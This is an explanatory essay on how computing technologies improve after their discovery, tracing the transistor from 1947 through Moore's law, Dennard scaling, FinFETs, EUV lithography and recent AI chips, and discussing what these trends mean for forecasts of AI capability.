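# Engineering progress after discovery in computing, and what it implies for technology forecasts

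## What does it mean to say that engineering follows discovery?

The first working version of a new device or method in computing is usually too costly or too fragile to be of much use. Engineers then spend years making it smaller, cheaper and more dependable. The first working demonstration of the principle is the discovery (or breakthrough). The later work, which improves the principle without replacing it, is post-discovery engineering.

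The transistor, the tiny electronic switch that fills every modern processor, is the standard example. On 16 December 1947 the physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, at AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories, used one to amplify a signal, by a factor of up to 100 according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*. IEEE Spectrum's *How the First Transistor Worked* describes a thumb-size slab of germanium with a spring pushing two strips of gold foil into its surface. By comparison, Rubin, the NVIDIA processor for AI work covered in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (January 2026), has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each piece at around 800 square millimetres. That is about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, so each one has a patch about 70 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre)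 across.

The price of a single transistor has also fallen, by a factor of at least 180 million before correcting for inflation. A modern note to Radio-Electronics' *Transistor Production at All-Time High Level* (1952) gives $18 as typical for that year, when a vacuum tube, the older part that did the same job, cost a dollar or two. By the mid-2000s, a transistor cost less than one ten-millionth of a dollar, according to *Will Future Measurement Needs of the Semiconductor Industry Be Met?*

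People generalize from cases like this one that the first version of a technology is poor, that it then improves quickly for a long time, and that most of its eventual value comes from those improvements. Radio & Television News (1956) made a similar point while the transistor was still a niche part, writing that "invention is only the first step along the hard road" to decent performance at an acceptable price. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, claims that poor first versions and quick improvement are typical of technology in general, though he has not checked either claim rigorously and thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns he lists is mostly wrong.

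The claim about value has better numbers behind it, though they come from a single industry. Kline and Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* cites a 1958 study in which John Enos followed four new processes in petroleum refining. Introducing a new process cut costs by an average of 1.5 percent a year, and improving it later cut them by considerably more.

Enos measured how much of the fall in cost came after the first introduction. That is narrower and easier to defend than a claim about how much of a technology's value came from the later work. Without the discovery, the later work would have nothing to improve, so we can't divide the value between the two, just as we can't divide a field's area between its length and its width.

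### Where the clock starts

Discovery, first useful product and wide use are separate events, and for the transistor they came years apart. Bell Labs announced the transistor in June 1948, and AT&T's manufacturing arm was making it in quantity by 1951. In 1952 Sonotone released the first American consumer product to use it, a $229.50 hearing aid with one transistor and two vacuum tubes, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. By 1954, 97 percent of hearing aids used only transistors.

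The date when the transistor came into wide use depends on the product. Nearly all hearing aids used it within seven years of its discovery, but in 1955 transistors were still barely used in radio and television. Radio & Television News reported that little more than three million transistors were sold that year, against about 250 million tubes a year for new entertainment equipment.

The starting date is just as debatable. By the definition above it is December 1947, but inventors had been filing patents on transistor-like devices since 1925, and the device that Bardeen and Brattain got to work is not the kind used in today's chips. *Beyond the Silicon Plateau* dates the bipolar junction transistor to 1948 and the metal–oxide–semiconductor field-effect transistor (MOSFET) to 1959. According to IEEE Spectrum, the MOSFET took over integrated circuits in the late 1970s, so someone interested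 in modern chips could reasonably start with it.

The choice of starting point changes both the length of the engineering phase and its apparent pace. Measured to Rubin's launch, the phase has lasted about a century from the first patent, 78 years from the Bell Labs device, or about 66 years from the MOSFET. Going from one transistor to 336 billion takes a little over 38 doublings, or one every 2.6, 2.0 or 1.7 years, respectively.

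Choosing an early enough starting point also makes the claim that first versions are poor almost impossible to refute, because most technologies descend from something that barely worked. Kline and Rosenberg think it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date. Anyone testing the pattern should choose the starting event before looking at the improvement.

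### What improves, and how fast

Calling a computer "better" also requires a unit of measurement. Cost per computation is what a buyer pays for a given amount of calculation. Energy per operation determines how long a battery lasts and how much work a data centre can do with a given power supply. Component density is the number of transistors in a given area of chip.

A technology can be better on one of these measures and worse on another, as the transistor was in the early 1950s. It cost roughly ten times as much as a tube and was no smaller, according to American Heritage's *1947 fifty years ago*, but it used less energy. PBS's *Hearing Aid* (1999) puts the cost of replacing a hearing aid's batteries at $10 with transistors, down from close to $100 with tubes. That advantage was decisive for someone who wore the batteries around the waist, but the owner of a radio plugged into the wall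 had much less to gain.

A further measure, training compute for a fixed result, applies to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text by means of a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training it means feeding it enormous amounts of text and nudging those numbers, again and again, until the predictions get better. Running it means leaving the numbers alone and letting the program produce text for a user, one piece at a time. Both come down to arithmetic, and the unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. (Rubin can perform up to 50 million billion of these a second, though only in a very coarse number format.)

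Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new method needs 10²³, the new method is ten times as efficient, regardless of chip prices. The measure is useful because it separates better methods from better hardware. It does not include the compute needed each time the model is used.

Many such quantities have grown or shrunk exponentially for long stretches, meaning they changed by the same factor over equal periods. A single number then describes the trend, either the doubling time or, for a falling cost, the halving time. Something that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* years.

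Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives a doubling time of two years for the number of transistors on a chip. At that pace, a quantity doubles five times in ten years and grows 32-fold (2⁵). If the doubling time were eight months, it would double fifteen times and grow 32,768-fold (2¹⁵). Cutting the doubling time to a third therefore cubes the growth factor (32³ = 32,768).

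A small error in a short doubling time therefore produces a large error in a ten-year forecast. The ten-year factor drops to about 10,000 if the true doubling time is nine months, and rises to about 145,000 if it is seven. Few datasets on a young technology are precise enough to distinguish seven months from nine with much confidence.

A technology can improve for decades without improving quickly. The price of a transistor fell by a factor of 180 million between 1952 and 2005, which is a little over 27 halvings, or one in just under two years. Electric power stations improved for about as long, but much more slowly. Kline and Rosenberg note that they burned seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, through a stream of small changes that most people would struggle to name. That is about three halvings, one every 17 to 20 years.

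### Exponentials and S-curves

Exponential growth is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, as Our World in Data explains. No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. The usual alternative is an S-curve, most often the logistic function *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the steepness and *t*₀ is the inflection point, when absolute growth is fastest. Long before *t*₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is very nearly exponential. At *t*₀ the curve reaches half its ceiling, and after that it flattens.

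So we cannot tell the two apart from early data, and a recent dispute over AI shows how much the difference matters. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the "time horizons" of AI models, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original 2025 analysis found that this figure had doubled every seven months since 2019.

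Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and put the inflection at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a far smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they concede that the comparison is unfair, because each fit minimises a different kind of error, and that data alone cannot rule out either shape. On their curve, only one more doubling was possible after the inflection. The predicted slowdown did not happen. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reproduce METR's plot with models up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, and the rise is still exponential.

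Ge and colleagues have a second model that holds up better. In it, overall capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the later technique of training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. As one curve flattens, the other steepens, and the product can look exponential as long as new curves keep arriving. Ge and colleagues place the reasoning curve's inflection point in June 2026, just after the last point on the plot, so the plot is a much weaker test of this model.

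The history of chip density gives some support to the general idea. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* finds that density grew in waves, rising at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changing for three or more. If those figures were exact, density would double every 1.8 years during a climb and every 2.7 years over a whole cycle. Someone extrapolating from a climb alone would forecast a thousandfold gain over the next eighteen years, but density would rise only a hundredfold over those two cycles.

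A time horizon also differs from a transistor count because it is a statistical estimate, and its unit may not represent the same amount of progress at every point on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore does not necessarily mean that the models' abilities are improving steadily.

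### Two different forecasts

A forecaster might want to predict both when a capability will arrive and how fast it will then improve. Evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other. Estimating a rate of improvement requires a series of measurements, and there is nothing to measure before the discovery. For example, nobody could have plotted transistor prices in 1940, because the transistor had not been invented.

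In 1940, the evidence relevant to when the transistor would arrive included how well physicists understood the surface of a semiconductor and how many of them were trying to build such a device. Two German physicists near Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built almost the same device by June 1948, which suggests that the field was ready for the invention. A cost curve would not have shown this. Likewise, no one could have predicted from the 22 years between the first patent and the first working transistor that its price would later halve every two years, because a long wait can be followed by rapid improvement or by none.

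The two forecasts do merge when the capability lies further along an existing trend, because the trend's rate then gives the date. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. A working month of 160 hours is 2,400 times as long, or a little over 11 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take six and a half years, until the autumn of 2029. This is close to METR's 2025 forecast that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

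Extending the trend gives a reliable forecast only if improving the existing methods is enough to reach the predicted level, a condition Ge and colleagues stress. If earlier stretches of the trend each needed a new breakthrough, extending it means predicting that more breakthroughs will come on time, and a doubling time cannot predict when they will occur.

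## How did the transistor improve after 1947?

Between 1948 and 1960 engineers changed the transistor's structure, its material and how they made it, usually to fix a particular fault. They then spent six decades making it smaller. Most of the numbers that forecasters quote come from this shrinking, but it depended on the earlier changes.

### Removing the faults

Bardeen and Brattain's point-contact transistor worked only while its gold contacts stayed pressed against the germanium. According to the Computer History Museum's *IC at fifty* (2009), the physicist William Shockley saw that it would be hard to manufacture reliably in large numbers. Shockley had organized the Bell Labs group and resented having had no part in the discovery. In January 1948 he conceived the junction transistor, which has no pressed contacts to slip. It has three alternating layers of n-type germanium, in which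 traces of one impurity provide spare electrons, and p-type germanium, in which traces of another create a shortage of them. A small current into the thin middle layer controls a much larger one through all three.

Nobody could make a good junction transistor at first, because the available germanium was too impure and uneven. Gordon Teal, a Bell Labs chemist, thought the solution was to grow large single crystals by slowly drawing a seed out of molten germanium, and he built the equipment with little support from his managers. His colleague Morgan Sparks dropped pellets of impurity into the melt to form the transistor's layers, and by 1951 the resulting transistors outperformed the best point-contact ones. Around the same time, William Pfann found he could purify germanium by melting one short zone after another along a bar, which swept the impurities to the ends and reduced them to as low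 as one part in ten billion.

Germanium transistors leak current when they are supposed to be off, which is bad in a computer, and they work only between 0 and 70 °C. Silicon works from −55 to 125 °C but is harder to purify, since it melts at a much higher temperature and reacts with almost everything. Morris Tanenbaum made a silicon transistor at Bell Labs in January 1954, but Bell Labs thought the method unattractive for production and did not pursue it. Texas Instruments made its own that April and therefore had almost no competition for several years. Silicon was the industry's preferred material by the end of the decade, even though it was still slower than germanium. Fairchild Semiconductor did not match germanium's speed until 1961, under a $500,000 contract from the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray.

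Silicon also forms a useful oxide. In 1955 the gas in a Bell Labs furnace briefly caught fire, and the resulting water vapour left a glassy layer of silicon dioxide on the wafers inside. Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick found that this layer keeps some impurities out, so they could etch small windows in it and add those impurities only to the silicon underneath. Two of their colleagues then borrowed photolithography from printed circuit board manufacturing to make the windows. They coated the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shone light on it through a patterned mask, washed away the film where the windows should be, and etched the uncovered oxide. One exposure could now pattern many devices at once, instead of each device needing separate work.

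Fairchild's first transistors, which it sold to IBM in 1958 for $150 each, had exposed junctions that could be shorted by tiny particles flaking off the inside of the metal package. Jean Hoerni solved this by leaving the oxide on the finished device as a protective cover. He had written down the idea in December 1957, but Fairchild was busy getting its first product out, and most engineers believed that the oxide was contaminated after use and had to be removed. His "planar" transistor worked in March 1959. It leaked far less current than earlier transistors, and every part of it could be made from one side of the wafer.

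A computer needed thousands of transistors, and these improvements did not make them easier to connect. In September 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a whole circuit out of germanium, but he joined its parts with fine gold wires, a method unsuited to mass production. Robert Noyce of Fairchild realized that the oxide Hoerni had used to fix a reliability fault was also an insulator, so aluminium lines could run across the top of it and connect the components below. This made the integrated circuit practical, and in May 1960 Fairchild had working chips with four transistors and five resistors each.

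The type of transistor in today's chips, the MOSFET, dates from the same years. It has a metal gate on top of a thin layer of oxide. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the silicon beneath and opens a conducting channel between two terminals, the source and the drain. Shockley had tried something similar in 1945, but electrons trapped at the surface blocked the effect. In 1959 John Atalla and Dawon Kahng of Bell Labs found that a grown oxide layer greatly reduced the trapping. Their device was slow, and the telephone system had no pressing need for it, so Bell Labs dropped it. Other companies put MOSFETs on sale in 1964, and more than 99 percent of microchips now use them.

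A further improvement, CMOS, pairs two opposite kinds of MOSFET so that current flows almost only when they switch. Engineers invented it in 1963, but chip makers did not adopt it until the 1980s, when the power use of their existing chips had risen from one watt to more than ten. A CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar older one, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005).

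These devices were a series of replacements, but a plot of transistor prices joins them in a single line, which makes them easy to mistake for the steady refinement of one invention.

### What Moore counted

Once manufacturers were printing circuits, they could improve them by printing finer patterns. Printing a wafer takes about as long whether each circuit on it has ten components or a thousand. The roboticist Rodney Brooks shows how large the gains are in *The End of Moore's Law*. Components lie on a flat surface, so shrinking their length and width by a factor of √2 fits twice as many into the same area. After 25 such steps, the components are about 5,800 times narrower and 34 million times as many fit.

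*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) made the first well-known forecast of how many components a chip would hold. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild, counted all components, including resistors and diodes, though people usually remember him as counting only transistors. He focused on the number of components per chip that made each one cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the chip, so beyond a certain point the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that point was about 50 components. Moore expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component down to a tenth of its 1965 level, and 65,000 by 1975.

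That is a doubling every year for ten years, and the forecast held up even though he based it on very little data. Brooks points out that the graph has only four real data points, for 1962 to 1965, plus a single transistor for 1959.

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and he returned to the subject with better data. This time, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) plotted the number of components on the most complex chips, whether or not they were the cheapest per component. This number had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly wasting less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components.

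The cleverness was nearly used up. The newest memory chip on his graph packed its components almost as tightly as the line width permitted, and Moore thought there was at most another factor of four to be had. He saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. (On his own figures, chip area and line width alone would have doubled the count every 1.7 years.)

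Our World in Data also finds a doubling time of two years for the decades since. Moore's 1975 forecast deserves more attention from forecasters than his famous 1965 one, because it correctly predicted a slowdown that extending the line on his graph would have missed. He could predict the slowdown because he knew which sources of growth made up the trend. His method works only when those sources are few and measurable, and it can't account for sources that nobody has thought of yet.

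### Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors were also faster, and chips with thousands of times more of them did not overheat. These results, which Moore's counts do not explain, follow from a set of rules that Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out at IBM in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

Suppose that engineers divide every dimension of a MOSFET by a factor *k*, including the thickness of the oxide, and divide the voltage by *k* as well. (They must also add *k* times as much impurity to the silicon.) The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the charges move at the same speed over a shorter path. The rest follows in a few steps:

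- Each transistor takes up 1/*k*² of the area, so *k*² times as many fit on the chip.
- The current *I* through each one falls by *k*.
- The capacitance *C*, which is the charge needed per volt to switch the transistor, is proportional to area divided by oxide thickness. It falls by *k*²/*k* = *k*.
- The delay is the time the current takes to deliver that charge, *CV*/*I*. Each of the three quantities falls by *k*, so the delay falls by *k*.
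- The power per transistor is *VI*, which falls by *k*².
- With *k*² times as many transistors, each using 1/*k*² of the power, the power per unit of area does not change.

A typical value of *k* for one generation of chips is 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012). The table shows the effect of one such step and, for comparison, of the same shrink if the voltage stays constant and designers still raise the clock rate by a factor of *k*.

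| Quantity | Dennard's rule | With *k* = 1.4 | Same shrink, voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, width, thickness | ÷ *k* | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit area | × *k*² | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Delay | ÷ *k* | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ *k*³ | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ *k*² | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | 1.00 | 1.96 |

Each generation offered twice as many transistors, running 40 percent faster, while producing the same heat. After ten generations, density would be up about 840-fold, and each switching operation would use about 1/24,000 of the energy.

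Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with *k* = 5 by comparing an ordinary transistor, whose channel was 5 micrometres long (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), with one scaled down to 1 micrometre. When they plotted the small device's current and voltage on scales five times finer, the two sets of curves nearly coincided. They also reported two things that did not scale. Thinner wires have more resistance, so signals take as long to travel along a shrunken wire as along the original. The small current that leaks through a transistor below its switching voltage also does not shrink as the rule requires.

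### Why Dennard scaling ended

Chip makers followed the rule for a much shorter time than its reputation suggests. Horowitz and colleagues recount that chip makers kept the supply at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, so that new chips would fit existing systems. The power saved by moving to CMOS made this possible. Voltage then fell roughly in step with size for about a decade. Even in those years, power per unit of area kept growing because designers doubled the clock rate every generation, while faster transistors alone would have raised it by 40 percent.

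Leakage stopped engineers from continuing to lower the threshold voltage as they shrank transistors. A MOSFET turns on when the gate voltage passes this threshold. Below it, the current falls exponentially but never reaches zero, and the rate of the fall depends on temperature, not on the size of the device. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, every 60 millivolts below the threshold cuts the current by a factor of ten, so lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts lets a hundred times as much current through a transistor that is meant to be off. This leakage was too small to matter when chips had a few thousand transistors, but it became a large part of their power consumption when they had hundreds of millions.

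Once the threshold voltage could fall no further, the supply voltage could not keep falling at its old rate, because a transistor is very slow when its supply is barely above its threshold. Chenming Hu, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the figures in IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011). The industry used 2.5 volts for its 250-nanometre transistors, 1.8 volts at 180 nanometres and 1.3 volts at 130. On that trend, 90-nanometre transistors would have used 0.9 volts and 45-nanometre transistors 0.45 volts, but the industry used 1.2 and 0.9. Energy use is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the 45-nanometre chips needed four times as much energy as they would have on the old trend.

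With the voltage fixed, a normal shrink with a normal increase in clock rate nearly doubles the heat from each square millimetre, as the last column of the table above shows. Even at a constant clock rate, the heat rises by 40 percent. Around 2005 designers largely gave up on raising clock rates. They still had more transistors every generation, so they looked for other ways to get more computing out of them.

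One way to save energy was to put several processors, or cores, on the same chip. A circuit that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage, so two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy. This only helps if the work can be split neatly between the cores, and a lot of software can't be split that way. Specialised circuits avoid that problem by giving up generality. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch and decode instructions, and a circuit built for one job can skip most of that. Horowitz and colleagues thought that reformulating the problem in this way could cut the power a task needs by orders of magnitude, more than any other method, though only for that task.

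While Dennard scaling lasted, engineers gained little by building unusual computers. Brooks describes several ambitious designs that failed because ordinary processors overtook them within a few years. His main exception is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally made for video games and does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training a language model also consists mostly of arithmetic that can be split up and done at the same time, so AI developers could keep making large gains from hardware after ordinary software had stopped getting much faster.

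### Two long waits

Multiple cores and specialised circuits made better use of the available transistors. To keep shrinking transistors, the industry needed to change their shape and print them with a new kind of light. Researchers had demonstrated both in the 1980s.

The new shape was the FinFET. In a flat transistor, the gate sits on top of the channel, and when the channel is very short, current can leak through the silicon underneath, where the gate has little control. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped over it, so the gate controls it from several sides. IEEE, the engineering association, dates the first demonstration to 1989, at the Japanese company Hitachi. Hu's group at Berkeley published a version designed for manufacture in 1999. Intel's first FinFET chips came off the production line in 2011, 22 years after the first demonstration and 12 years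 after the Berkeley version.

FinFETs were delayed partly because they were hard to manufacture. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* explains that a fin must be only a half to a third as wide as the gate is long, and gate length was already the critical dimension. But the main reason was that the industry did not need them. When IEEE (2020) asked Hu why it had taken so long, he replied, "It was not broken yet", referring to the flat transistor.

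When companies asked Hu in 2000 how long production would take, he forecast about ten years and was off by one year. He had a working device and a good idea of when the old one would fail, since the US defence research agency DARPA had asked in 1996 for switches that would work below 25 nanometres and the industry was shrinking its transistors on a predictable schedule. The FinFET arrived at 22 nanometres. Forecasters seldom have both pieces of information, but here they were enough to predict fairly accurately, from the trend in transistor size, when a new device would arrive.

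Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took longer, for a different reason. Machines can print finer patterns with light of a shorter wavelength, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the light it replaced. But glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum. According to *EUV Lithography*, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT gave the first demonstration in 1986, with a resolution of 4 micrometres. That was coarser than factories were already printing, and in SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* he recalls a highly sceptical audience. By 1990, AT&T had printed details of 50 nanometres.

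EUV lithography reached volume production in 2019, according to Yen's *EUV lithography*. That was 33 years after Kinoshita's demonstration. For much of that time, the industry wanted to use EUV but couldn't, because no one could make a bright enough light source. The design that was eventually adopted fires a laser at droplets of molten tin. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* puts its output at an unstable 30 watts in 2007 and 250 watts, roughly the level needed for mass production, in 2014. The chips went on sale five years later.

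Either wait would have been hard to predict from the demonstration alone. EUV lithography came into use eight years after the FinFET, although in 1990 it looked the more advanced of the two because it had already printed details finer than any factory would need for more than a decade. Their successors seem to be arriving faster. A timeline by KLA, which makes inspection equipment for chip factories, shows Samsung starting volume production in 2022 of "gate-all-around" transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds the channel. Yen reports that EUV machines with sharper optics became available in 2024. Both successors refine technologies that already worked in factories, so they are weak evidence about how long the next new principle will take.

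### Energy per operation

The number of computations a computer can do with a given amount of energy used to double about every 18 months. This is called Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. *Dennard scaling* treats it as a consequence of Moore's law and Dennard's rule together. If each generation takes two years and cuts the energy per switch by a factor of *k*³, the energy halves every 1.4 years, or about 17 months, which roughly agrees with Koomey's law.

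With the voltage stuck, each shrink cuts the energy only by *k*, and halving it takes about four years. Actual progress has slowed, but by less than that. Rahman (2024) finds in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. The pace is somewhat slower in a more recent comparison from *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half years. Designers have made up much of what they lost when Dennard scaling ended, largely by making chips more specialised.

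There is a physical limit to how far this can go, at least for ordinary computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasure takes a bit that could be 0 or 1 and leaves it in a known state. This halves the number of possible states, so the bit's entropy falls by *k*_B ln 2, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant (unrelated to the scaling factor *k*). The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, so at temperature *T* the erasure must release at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of heat. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

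NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second per watt, by Rahman's figures. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 250 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. This ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because an arithmetic operation inside a chip erases many bits. If we assume it erases a thousand, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 250,000. At 40 percent improvement a year, closing that gap would take 37 years, compared with 57 years for a factor of 250 million.

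Forecasters should not treat either number as the time remaining. The leakage that stopped the voltage from falling also comes from the random thermal motion of charges, and it became a serious obstacle when chips were still many orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum. Because of the limit, the trend must eventually stop unless engineers learn to compute without erasing information, which is possible in principle, but other obstacles have always come first.

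### AI chips in 2025 and 2026

Brooks thought that Moore's law was ending because engineers could not keep shrinking features that were already close to the smallest workable size. The newest AI chips suggest that the shrinking has slowed but not stopped. NVIDIA launched Rubin 22 months after it announced the Blackwell generation. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, and Rubin has 336 billion on about the same area of silicon. That is a 1.6-fold gain in density, or a doubling time of 2.6 years, though one pair of chips is thin evidence for a trend.

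Over the longer record, density has also grown more slowly than transistor counts. Moore wrote in 1965 that the tolerances of the time allowed one component in every square two-thousandths of an inch (51 micrometres) across. Rubin has one in every square 70 nanometres across. The density that manufacturing allows has therefore grown about 500,000-fold in 61 years, doubling every 3.2 years on average. The number of components on a chip grew much faster because chips also got bigger and designers learned to leave less of their area unused.

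Computing performance per dollar has improved faster than density. Epoch AI estimates that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more computing performance each year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year. Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven, at about 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then close to a doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, Epoch AI estimates, the doubling time has been about 2.5 years.

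Prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average chip bought at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas most of NVIDIA's customers pay a price that includes a large margin. If NVIDIA had to cut its margins, performance per dollar would jump without any progress in engineering.

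We can split up the recent gains much as Moore did in 1975. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip that began selling in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, at 5.5 times the price. Epoch's performance measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's score. By NVIDIA's counts, the P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, and Blackwell has 208 billion on about 1,600.

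The GB300 has about 14 times as many transistors as the P100, a factor of 2.6 from its larger area and 5.2 from denser packing. The rest of the improvement, a factor of about 15, comes partly from a faster clock but mostly from specialisation, above all from circuits that only multiply blocks of numbers together, which the P100 did not have. The total improvement is about 7.6 doublings, with 2.4 from density, 1.4 from chip area and 3.9 from everything else.

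Lower precision adds to that gain. The P100's fastest number format has 16 bits and the GB300's has four. With each chip using its fastest format, the GB300 performs about 800 times as many raw operations per second. Models still work surprisingly well at lower precision, but there is little room left to reduce it. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to eight or four, and four bits can be halved only twice before reaching one. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains were gone by 2025.

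Specialisation is harder to judge. Much of the gain since 2016 came from adding matrix circuits, which a designer can do only once. Further gains may come from parts of the system that a count of operations leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also includes memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model can produce text.

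The supply of computation has been growing much faster than the chips have been improving. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power every year, the remaining factor of about 1.7 must come from increased spending.

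## How long do computing discoveries wait before they are useful, and which never get there?

The transistor went from the laboratory to the market in about five years and then improved for decades. Other computing discoveries waited 25 years or more, and companies abandoned several after spending heavily on them, so anyone who treats the transistor as typical will expect too much of the next discovery.

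### Nine years and twenty-six years

In 1988 two groups of physicists, Albert Fert's in Orsay and Peter Grünberg's in Jülich, independently found that the electrical resistance of stacks of very thin iron and chromium layers changes sharply in a magnetic field. Each electron has a spin, which acts like a tiny magnet. Electrons pass easily through an iron layer magnetized in line with their spin and scatter in one magnetized the other way. When neighbouring iron layers are magnetized in opposite directions, every electron scatters in one layer or another. A magnetic field aligns the layers, so half of the electrons get through almost freely and the resistance drops. This effect, called giant magnetoresistance, can be used to make a very sensitive detector for the magnetized spots that store data on a hard disk. IBM began selling disks with such detectors in late 1997.

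The wait was only nine years because the detector was a better part for a machine that already existed. Disk makers already had customers, factories and read heads that used a weaker form of magnetoresistance, and they needed to read ever smaller spots. IBM's researchers still had to find a cheap way to deposit the layers and a design that responded to weak fields.

Neural networks took much longer to become useful. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. The usual training method, backpropagation, works back through the layers from the error at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, so that a computer can adjust them all slightly to reduce the error. *Lecture 18* (Finn and Anari, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1974 and its popularization to 1986. Neural networks became the dominant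 approach to AI only after one named AlexNet won a photograph-recognition contest in 2012, 38 years after the first date and 26 years after the second.

Neural networks had some practical use in the 1990s, when banks read cheques with ones designed by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and his colleagues. But most researchers had little respect for the approach. In the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun recalls that people mocked it, and he stopped working on it from 1996 to 2002.

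In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a neural network from 1989 to investigate whether such networks had been held back by poor methods or by slow computers and scarce data. LeCun and colleagues had trained the original to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had about 9,760 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes from a later collection. He then added newer methods one after another and, separately, gave the network about seven times as much data.

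| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| As published in 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy, 1989 methods | 82 |
| Plus a modern way of scoring its answers | 87 |
| Plus a modern rule for adjusting the connections | 72 |
| Plus copies of the images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Plus simpler units, some switched off at random in training | 32 |
| 1989 methods, seven times the data | 54 |
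| All the modern methods, seven times the data | 24 |

Better methods alone cut the errors by 61 percent, more data alone by 34 percent, and the two together by 71 percent. If their effects were independent, the combined cut would have been 74 percent. Some overlap makes sense because the most effective new method, shifting the images, creates more data from the existing data. But so few errors were left that chance could also explain the difference.

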